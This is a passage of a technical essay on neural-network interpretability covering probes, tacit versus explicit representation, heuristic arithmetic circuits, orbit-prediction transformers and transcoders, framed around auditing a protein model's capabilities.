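$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \wedge (a \vee c)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". One network was trained to use the left-hand formula. From its second layer on, linear maps scored almost perfectly for that formula and about 75% for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both, so the test no longer showed which formula the network used.

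A flexible map that also succeeds on untrained networks gives little evidence that a trained network represents a concept, because the map could succeed even if the network did not represent it. A linear probe avoids much of this problem, but its failure is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because it would also fail on onion representations and on the piece colours in Othello-GPT. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between these extremes.

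### Controls and limits

The simplest remedy is to restrict the map in advance. For instance, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of bounded size in its definition of a representation. Linear encodings are the easiest for the next layer to use, but a network can decode more complicated ones over several steps of computation, as the recurrent networks did. A definition limited to linear maps would exclude those encodings.

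Researchers can also measure how much a probe achieves by itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, in which researchers give words random labels and train the same probe on them. If the probe does well on these too, it is probably memorising words. The random network in the Othello study served a similar purpose. The nonlinear probe's error was about 25% on that network and 1.7% on the trained one, which was good evidence that training had encoded the board in the activations.

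Tests on new inputs help if the inputs are different enough. In the main sentence-completion experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained network. The trained network still matched perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a linear one. This result comes from only one task, but it suggests that much of the untrained network's earlier score came from memorised names.

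An auditor could train a nonlinear probe for active sites on some enzyme families, test it on others, and then repeat this with a copy of the protein model whose weights have been shuffled. If the probe did clearly better with the real model on the new families, that would be evidence that the model had learned something about active sites, but the probe's success on the families it was trained on would not be enough.

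Causal interventions can show whether the network uses the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposes a probe for true and false statements into SAE features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%.

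Interventions don't remove the dilemma, however, because Sutter and colleagues also used interventions to get perfect scores on untrained networks. The edit has to be simple so that it doesn't add knowledge the network lacks. Adding one fixed vector for "mine" can add little knowledge of Othello, whereas a trained map with many layers can add a lot.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw on philosophical work that sets three conditions for representing a property. Part of the system must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and that part must be able to misrepresent the property. A network with random weights may meet the first condition, but it can't meet the second for a task it doesn't perform.

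### Nonlinear encodings in large language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encoded a variable nonlinearly and used it. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a possible case in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A nonlinear map succeeded where a linear map trained the same way failed, though the doubts about flexible maps apply here too.

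*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim that all features are linear and cleanly separated is almost certainly false for transformers. However, part of its evidence is the work on circles, which are linear in the broader sense. It also finds plenty of evidence that linear directions approximate some concepts well.

There is little sign so far that large models store concepts in the length of their activation vectors. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes trained on whole activations with probes given only the activation's direction or only its length. Direction alone worked almost as well as the whole activation, while length alone was close to chance for every concept tested. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) offers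 a possible exception, with the working hypothesis that length carries information about how deeply a word is nested in a sentence's grammar.

These tests would not detect an onion, though, because an onion depends on the relative sizes of the vectors added together, and rescaling the whole activation leaves those ratios unchanged. Csordás and colleagues did not test any large language models, but they suspect that such models could learn similar encodings, because the models also have to fit many features into comparatively few dimensions.

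## Capabilities that need no internal concept

The need premise is that a network with a capability represents the concept that the capability calls for. Philosophers debated a similar claim decades before sparse autoencoders existed, and one of their examples comes from Daniel Dennett, who heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program had no goal or rule about bringing the queen out early, and did so as a side effect of rules about other things.

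In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) explains how a chess program could bring its queen out too early without having a goal to do so. In his example, the program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if nothing else scores well. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which makes sense later in the game. But few opening moves by the lesser pieces are aggressive, so the program keeps turning to the queen too soon. An auditor who searched the program for a goal about the queen would find none, and might wrongly predict that it would not move the queen early.

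Cummins also describes a less interesting possibility, in which the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece and creates the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs. This goal would appear in the program's memory during a game but not in its code. A dictionary describes a network's activations while the network runs, so it might contain a feature for such a goal, but it would not contain one for a habit that comes from the order in which the program considers its pieces.

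### Explicit and tacit representation

Dennett later distinguished three kinds of representation, which Spitzer (2016) explains with examples in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation, such as a sentence in a database, is physically stored in a system that can interpret and use it. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. If a system stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

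A tacit representation is built into the way the system works. For example, a pocket calculator adds 2 + 2 without looking up a rule. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but the rules of arithmetic exist only in the arrangement of its circuits. A calculator that looked up sums in a stored table would represent these arithmetic facts explicitly.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that to believe or want something is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation of it. On this view, a program that really wanted to bring its queen out early would need an internal symbol with that content. The need premise sets much the same requirement for neural networks, though Fodor allowed exceptions.

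Not every ability can depend on consulting an internal rule. If a chess player had to consult a statement of a rule before following it, they would need a second rule for applying that statement, a third for applying the second, and so on. At some point the player has to act without consulting a rule. Cummins makes the same point by distinguishing between representing a rule and executing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it contains no representation of a rule for stretching. It follows that some abilities have no explicit internal counterpart, but not that recognising active sites is one of them.

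Philosophers also disagree about whether tacit representations are really representations. Spitzer thinks they are, because a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it. Cummins says a system can contain information without representing it. The auditor's argument fails on either view. If the arrangement of the circuits counts as a representation, the need premise can still be true, but the form premise is false because an arrangement of circuits is not a direction in activation space. If it doesn't count, the need premise is false.

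### Davies's notion of tacit knowledge

Not every built-in habit should be called "tacit". A classifier that tells cats from dogs behaves as if it followed the rule that cats have pointy ears, but it may also behave as if it followed the rule that they have slit pupils. We can't tell from its correct answers alone which rule, if either, describes what happens inside it.

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a notion of tacit knowledge that lies between explicit representation and merely behaving as a rule describes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models, using questions about the location of the Eiffel Tower as an example. Davies set three conditions:

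- The inputs and outputs have meanings, as sentences do.
- A common internal mechanism handles all the inputs that concern the same fact, however someone words them.
- Those inputs share a property that makes the network process them in the same way.

A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail the condition about a common mechanism, even if it always answered "Paris".

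Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge. The activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that inputs can share a property without having identical activations. Language models place words with similar meanings close together in activation space, and this closeness may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

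Budding's main evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to reworded questions and left most unrelated facts alone. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only one of them. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the method for locating a fact may not identify where the model stores it.

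This account matters to an auditor because the common mechanism need not have a meaning that people can state. Davies's conditions require one process to handle all the relevant cases, and researchers can test this by changing the process and checking which answers change. Meng and colleagues changed the weights, which a dictionary of activations does not list.

### From known abilities to undiscovered features

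Researchers also use the need premise in reverse, to infer undiscovered features from known abilities. For example, because Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, one might conclude that the boroughs missing from its dictionary also have features, and that a larger dictionary would find them.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, objects that this follows only if a network has to represent its knowledge explicitly. If some knowledge is tacit, the network may have no feature for a borough that is missing from the dictionary. Assuming that all knowledge is explicit, someone who already knows that the model has the ability infers that the dictionary is incomplete, while an auditor who doesn't know infers that the model lacks the ability.

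For the boroughs, an incomplete dictionary is still the better explanation. Larger dictionaries found features for rarer concepts at a fairly predictable rate, which would be odd if those concepts had no features. Smith's objection is stronger for knowledge of how to do something. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

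Suppose AlphaZero has to choose between moves A and B. The network scores the position after A at 0.52 and the position after B at 0.58, so B looks better at first. The search then explores later positions, whose scores average 0.61 after A and 0.35 after B, because B loses a piece several moves later. The program plays A. In some sense it has determined that A is better, but the network never represented this comparison. It scored one position at a time, and the reasons for the choice are spread across all those scores.

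Smith accepts that the program must store its choice somewhere before it moves, but points out that the stored value represents the decision and not the reasons for it. A more serious limitation of the example is that AlphaZero's search is ordinary code outside the network, so the example shows that a whole system can have an ability its network lacks. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model, and offers the example only as proof that such abilities are possible.

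Someone could generate thousands of proteins with one model, score them with another program and keep the best few. This might yield proteins that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt. An audit that only inventories the model's features would not reveal this possibility.

### A network for exclusive-or

A network with two neurons is enough to show how an ability can be missing from a dictionary without any outside search. Let the input have two entries, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 1 if a property is present and 0 if not. The network computes

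$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the properties is present. This function, exclusive-or, is the earlier example of a concept that no linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can detect.

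Suppose an auditor has a dictionary of the input with two features, one for $a$ and one for $b$. The dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, so it is ideal by the usual measures. It has no feature for exclusive-or, although the network computes exclusive-or without error.

A larger dictionary wouldn't solve the problem. With room for a third feature, the sparsity penalty would favour one for "both properties", for the same reason it favours absorption. The other two would then respond to "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". An auditor could combine these two into an exclusive-or detector, but would still not know whether the network computes exclusive-or.

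To see why, keep the input the same and replace the rest of the network with

$$y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

This output is 1 only when both properties are present. The network now has a different ability, but its input activations are unchanged, so any dictionary trained on them is unchanged too. An auditor could not tell from that dictionary which of the two networks it came from. The networks differ in their weights, which determine how features interact. A dictionary describes the activations at one site, and the same activations can be used in many different computations.

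Looking one layer further on does little to support the need premise. A dictionary trained on $h_1$ and $h_2$ would list "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$", which are closer to exclusive-or, but exclusive-or itself appears as a single number only in the output. If the output counts as representing the concept, the premise is little more than the tautology that a network with the capability gives the right answers, and the auditor could have checked those without a dictionary.

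Large networks have many layers, and the result of one step often appears in the activations because later steps use it. Dictionaries for several layers would therefore catch more than a dictionary for one. They would still miss anything the network computes only in its last step or never computes as a separate quantity.

### Arithmetic by heuristics

Some abilities seem to depend on many partial rules, without the concept a person would use. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigates how four language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. It focuses on Llama 3 8B, an open model that reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit.

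The researchers looked for the relevant components by giving the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replacing one component's activation with its activation from a different problem, and measuring how far the answer shifted. The components that mattered formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance even with everything else fixed at its average value. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

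The researchers then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one such pattern, which the researchers call a heuristic.

Such rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 130 to 165, and a third to every answer that ends in 8. For 226 − 68, the correct answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. None of the neurons performs subtraction or the borrowing step taught in school.

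Nikankin and colleagues checked that the heuristics matter by switching off all the neurons of one type. On the problems to which that type applied, accuracy was initially 95% and fell by an average of 29%. The remaining heuristics often still produced the right answer. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched each problem brought accuracy close to zero.

They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. If so, an auditor who assumed that subtraction requires a concept of borrowing would find no such feature and wrongly conclude that the models cannot subtract. The models do represent other concepts, such as ranges of results, and a linear probe could read the answer from the later layers. The experiment therefore counts only against the need for one particular concept.

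Later work makes it less certain that these models lack a general algorithm for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark described a number helix in GPT-J, one of the same four models, and adding by rotation is much closer to a general method than a bag of heuristics is. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be reading one position on a circle of that helix. The bag of heuristics may therefore be a better description of the individual neurons than of the computation they carry out together. Researchers at Anthropic have since traced addition through a larger model with attribution graphs.

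Nikankin and colleagues had already called periodic features part of a more complex mechanism, and they warned that people had defined the types of heuristic. They also expected that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently. Their finding is good evidence about how individual neurons contribute to arithmetic in some models from 2021 to 2024, but weaker evidence that those models had no general method. A method spread over many neurons is hard to recognise by examining one neuron at a time.

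### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately without knowing Newton's law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn that law.

Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

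Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the transformer had learned to use these quantities, a little further training should have taught it to output the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems, plus two known forces from each of the 1,000 test systems. The masses don't change within a system, so the transformer only had to learn how the force changes with distance.

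The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the transformer's predictions. It found five different formulas in five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, doesn't include distance. The variety is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a search for a simple formula can return a different bad answer each time if none fits. The failure to find Newton's law is more convincing, because the same search recovered it in all five samples when a very simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

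Vafa and colleagues inferred what the transformer had learned from how it extrapolated, rather than looking inside it for a missing concept, partly because a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did look inside in *From Kepler to Newton*, and found that the data format was part of the problem.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random vector at the start of training. The transformer therefore had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it did so imperfectly. A linear readout of the positions from the trained vectors reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or a force that depends on their square.

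Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, with continuous coordinates instead of bins, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse's measurements, such as its length and width.

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
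| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the position $\mathbf{r}$ of a planet with acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ follows

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network given only two of a planet's positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, but it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

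The network with the longer history made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. An auditor who assumed that predicting orbits requires an accurate representation of force would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. Similarly, the single-cell models in Kendiukhov's inventories might predict gene activity without representing which gene regulates which.

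These results still come from linear probes. Liu and colleagues did not alter the networks' internal representations of the force or the ellipse to check whether the predictions changed, so their evidence that the networks use these quantities is indirect.

### Narrow and general abilities

The auditor can also use the orbit experiments to make a good reply. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits very well but failed when the task changed from predicting positions to predicting forces. Someone who knew it had no usable concept of Newtonian force could have predicted that failure. The auditor could therefore limit the need premise to general abilities, and say that a network must represent a concept if it can use that concept in a wide range of new tasks.

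This version of the premise is more plausible, and it covers many of the abilities that auditors worry about. Completing a familiar enzyme is a narrower ability than designing one unlike any in the training data. Similarly, the classifiers that found active sites from ESM-C's output did far worse on new protein families than on familiar ones, as one would expect if the output mostly encodes separate facts about each family.

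Vafa and colleagues found more support in Othello. They trained five types of network on game records, and each network's top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks on small sets of examples with random labels, giving the same label to any two games that had led to the same board. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to other games that reach that board. The networks did this only partly. They tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both, and a network can choose a legal move without telling such boards apart.

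The networks that relied more on the board also tended to do better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs. Reliance on the board correlated with accuracy on three such tasks at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, though these figures come from only a few types of network.

Othello also shows a weakness in the reply. A linear probe had read the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT, a transformer similar to the one Vafa and colleagues trained on games. A network can apparently contain a concept and still make little use of it when learning a new task from a few examples, so finding the concept would wrongly suggest a general ability. How badly a network transfers also depends on the test. In judging who had more discs, Vafa and colleagues' transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same type of network without that training.

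Whether a missing concept implies a missing general ability has been tested less directly. Vafa and colleagues measured transfer but did not search the orbit transformer for the concept of force. Liu and colleagues searched for the concept without measuring transfer, and they only speculate that a network with a Newtonian representation would cope better with unfamiliar situations. A useful test would be to fine-tune their two kinds of network to predict forces from a few examples. If the limited premise is right, the network that receives only two positions should learn faster, even though it is worse at predicting orbits.

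The auditor would also need to know which concept a general ability requires. Ellipses accurately describe the orbit of any single planet around a sun, but fail when a third body exerts a strong pull. For a protein model, "active site" may be the right concept for some new tasks, but for others the model might do just as well with the shape of a pocket and its conserved residues.

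## What transcoders add

A dictionary trained only on a layer's input could not distinguish the exclusive-or network from the one that computes "both properties", because the two have identical inputs. A transcoder, which is a dictionary also trained to predict each layer's output, could distinguish them.

In a transformer, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. The MLP reads the activation, passes it through thousands of neurons and adds the result back to the activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate the MLP with a wider network in which few features are active at a time. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE:

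$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The two methods differ in what the decoder has to match. In their simplest forms, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

In a transcoder, $w_i$ is therefore the pattern in the MLP's input that activates the feature, and $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the output. Each feature describes a small step of computation, whereas an SAE feature describes part of an activation.

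Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people could still interpret the features. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia 410M and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, so the change of task did not make the features harder to interpret.

### Reading a connection from the weights

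Suppose researchers have one SAE for the activations before an MLP and another for those after it, and want to know which earlier features activate a later one. The earlier features act through the MLP's neurons, whose response depends on the whole input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an earlier feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature activates a later one there, but not whether Polish surnames always activate it or whether English surnames would too.

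With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same position, is a simple product:

$$f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot w_j)$$

The strength $f_i(x)$ depends on the input, but the product $d_i \cdot w_j$ depends only on the weights.

Suppose an early feature responds to a sequence pattern common around catalytic serines and writes the vector $d_i = (0.5,\ 2)$, and a later feature for active sites reads with the vector $w_j = (1,\ 0.5)$. The connection between them is $0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ on every protein. On a residue where the early feature has strength 2, it contributes 3 to the later one. If $b_j = -1$ and nothing else contributes, the later feature has strength 2. For another later feature with $w_j = (2,\ -0.5)$, the connection would be $1 - 1 = 0$. That feature might be active on the same residues, but the early feature would not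 be a direct cause of its activity.

Influences that pass through attention need an extra factor for how strongly one position attends to another, and this factor depends on the input. Connections read from the weights alone can also mislead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that these connections were often hard to interpret because of interference, where two features can have a sizeable connection even if they are never active together.

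The weights can also help researchers label features. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each word fragment in GPT-2's vocabulary would directly activate one first-layer feature. The top fragments included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which pointed to Eastern European surnames before anyone had read any text. This method would be less useful for a protein model, whose vocabulary is little more than the twenty amino acids.

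### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \sum_i f_i^{(k)}\, d_i^{(k \to \ell)},$$

where $f_i^{(k)}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at layer $k$, and $d_i^{(k \to \ell)}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$. In a network with ten layers, a feature that reads at layer 3 has eight such directions. Training minimises the prediction errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

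A cross-layer transcoder simplifies the description when several layers do much the same thing. It can use one feature throughout, while separate transcoders might need a copy of that feature at each layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

### Which premises this helps

Transcoders help most with the need premise, because the auditor no longer has to assume that an ability requires an internal representation of a particular concept. The auditor can look for a path from input to output instead of a feature with the expected name. For example, if a model subtracts without any feature for borrowing, its transcoders might still show how features for ranges and remainders combine to favour the right answer. But transcoders cover only the steps in the MLPs, and some abilities may depend on how attention determines which information to move between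 tokens.

Using a transcoder instead of an SAE doesn't make the form premise more likely to hold. Each feature still responds along a single direction and must be active on few inputs, so a transcoder would probably split a circle or curve into pieces, as an SAE does.

Training a transcoder can also fail to recover a feature. The loss is an average over the training data, so missing a step that the network takes on one protein in a million hardly raises it. If an auditor finds no active-site step in a transcoder, training may have missed it, just as training an SAE may miss an active-site feature.

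### The right output by another route

A transcoder can predict a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does, just as two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this problem a lack of mechanistic faithfulness. It means that a transcoder can give a clear account of a computation the network doesn't perform, whereas an SAE with clear features still describes what the activations contain, even though it may be an awkward way to describe the computation.

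Olah demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then trained another on data in which 5% of the inputs were a single repeated input, $p$, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. This transcoder learned a feature specifically for $p$, although the layer treats $p$ like any other input.

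A simplified version of that feature is

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2).$$

On $p$, the sum is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and correctly outputs $p$. This one active feature produces the same output as three active neurons in the layer, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The ordinary features for the first three places also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$.

The two mechanisms give the same answer on $p$ but respond differently to small changes. A Jacobian is a table of these responses. Each row stands for an output, each column for an input, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. For the first three places, at $p$, the Jacobians of the layer and of the simplified feature are

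$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises only the first output of the layer, but all three outputs of the feature.

Olah therefore proposed Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model, so the method compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction $v$:

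$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

The average over many directions equals the full penalty, up to a constant. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly wrong.

Olah presents the result as preliminary and expects difficulties in real models. A transcoder could match the network's Jacobian artificially by learning barely active features with large weights, which would change the transcoder's Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, its Jacobian includes traces of those purposes, which a good description should leave out.

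Protein databases contain many near-copies of well-studied proteins, so memorised features are a plausible risk. A transcoder might learn a feature for one common enzyme even though the protein model uses a general rule to locate that enzyme's active site. The transcoder's general feature would then be inactive on this enzyme, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the enzyme, when only the transcoder had.

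An ordinary transcoder has to predict each layer's output from that layer's true input, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a small logical network whose true circuit is known, and finds that it can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour. If a protein model first identified the enzyme family and then used it to find the active site, such a transcoder might link a sequence pattern directly to the site, leaving out the enzyme family even though the model had computed it.

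### Features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how closely transcoders imitate MLP layers. They studied 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and compared each feature with the MLP's neurons.

A neuron in these models reads its input along two directions, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

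$$a = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative values and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to $u + g$ if $a$ is positive and to $u - g$ if $a$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two possible features. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the test) with those of the same neuron.

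Neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries but were active far more often than other features. The figures below use the 0.6 cut-off and come from a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Their share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
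| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% |

The share of activations depends a good deal on the layer and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model's layers, the share ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. Even so, much of the information a transcoder provides about late layers can be obtained from the neurons without training anything.

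In one test, most of the remaining features changed with the random seed, so they did not reliably reveal anything new. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. With about 262,000 features, roughly 89% of the neuron features had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about 3% of the other features. Increasing the dictionary to a million features raised the number of matched features only from 20,400 to 22,000. At least with this design, transcoders therefore share the SAE's dependence on the seed.

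JumpReLU transcoders, which keep every feature whose strength exceeds a learned threshold rather than a fixed number of features, gave a different result. At the same dictionary size, about 67,000 of their features recurred with a new seed, but only about 13,000 features in the dictionary were neuron features, so at least 54,000 features were stable without copying a neuron. These features weaken the case that only neuron features are real, though Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they are.

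The other features do worse when Jacobians are compared. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobian of a Gemma 3 4B layer and that of its transcoder. The similarity is 1 if the two Jacobians are proportional. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

A score of 0.3 is not as bad as it looks, since no description with so few active parts could match the full Jacobian. But in late layers, the MLP's strongest neurons, used without a dictionary, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. The measure covers only small changes to the input, so removing a low-scoring feature entirely could still matter.

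An experiment on addition suggests that this can happen. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the activation. Removing all 87 reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 probably carry some of the same information as the 63.

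Training choices also affect which features a transcoder finds. Starting the encoder from the directions of real neurons instead of random ones raised the share of features that read in roughly the same direction as a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, and did so faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore predict a layer's output about equally well, so low error doesn't show which one better describes the computation.

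The neurons also allow a rare test of recovery, because researchers know what there is to find. In a TopK transcoder with 32,000 features, 78% of the Gemma layer's 10,240 neurons had a feature that wrote in a similar direction. The share levelled off at 93% in larger transcoders, so 7% of the neurons had no close counterpart even among a million features. A neuron isn't a concept, though, and a transcoder could reproduce a neuron's effect by combining features.

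### Word pairs that neurons miss

Neurons are not a complete substitute for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they chose the single neuron or transcoder feature in the first six layers that best distinguished text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated that unit contained the pair.

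In Gemma 3 4B, 75.6% of the pairs had a specialised transcoder feature, while 0.0% had a specialised neuron. Yet groups of eight neurons could detect the pairs almost perfectly, with an average AUC of at least 0.98 in each layer. An inventory of individual neurons would therefore have listed nearly all 1,500 pairs as absent, even though the neurons together contained the information.

The result for Qwen 3 4B was much weaker, at 21.7% for a transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. That transcoder used a training method that also requires smaller portions of the dictionary to work alone. A standard TopK transcoder for the same model detected the pairs about as accurately but passed the check on only 2.6% of them. Since the language model was the same, most of the features "missing" from the standard transcoder were missing because of how it was trained.

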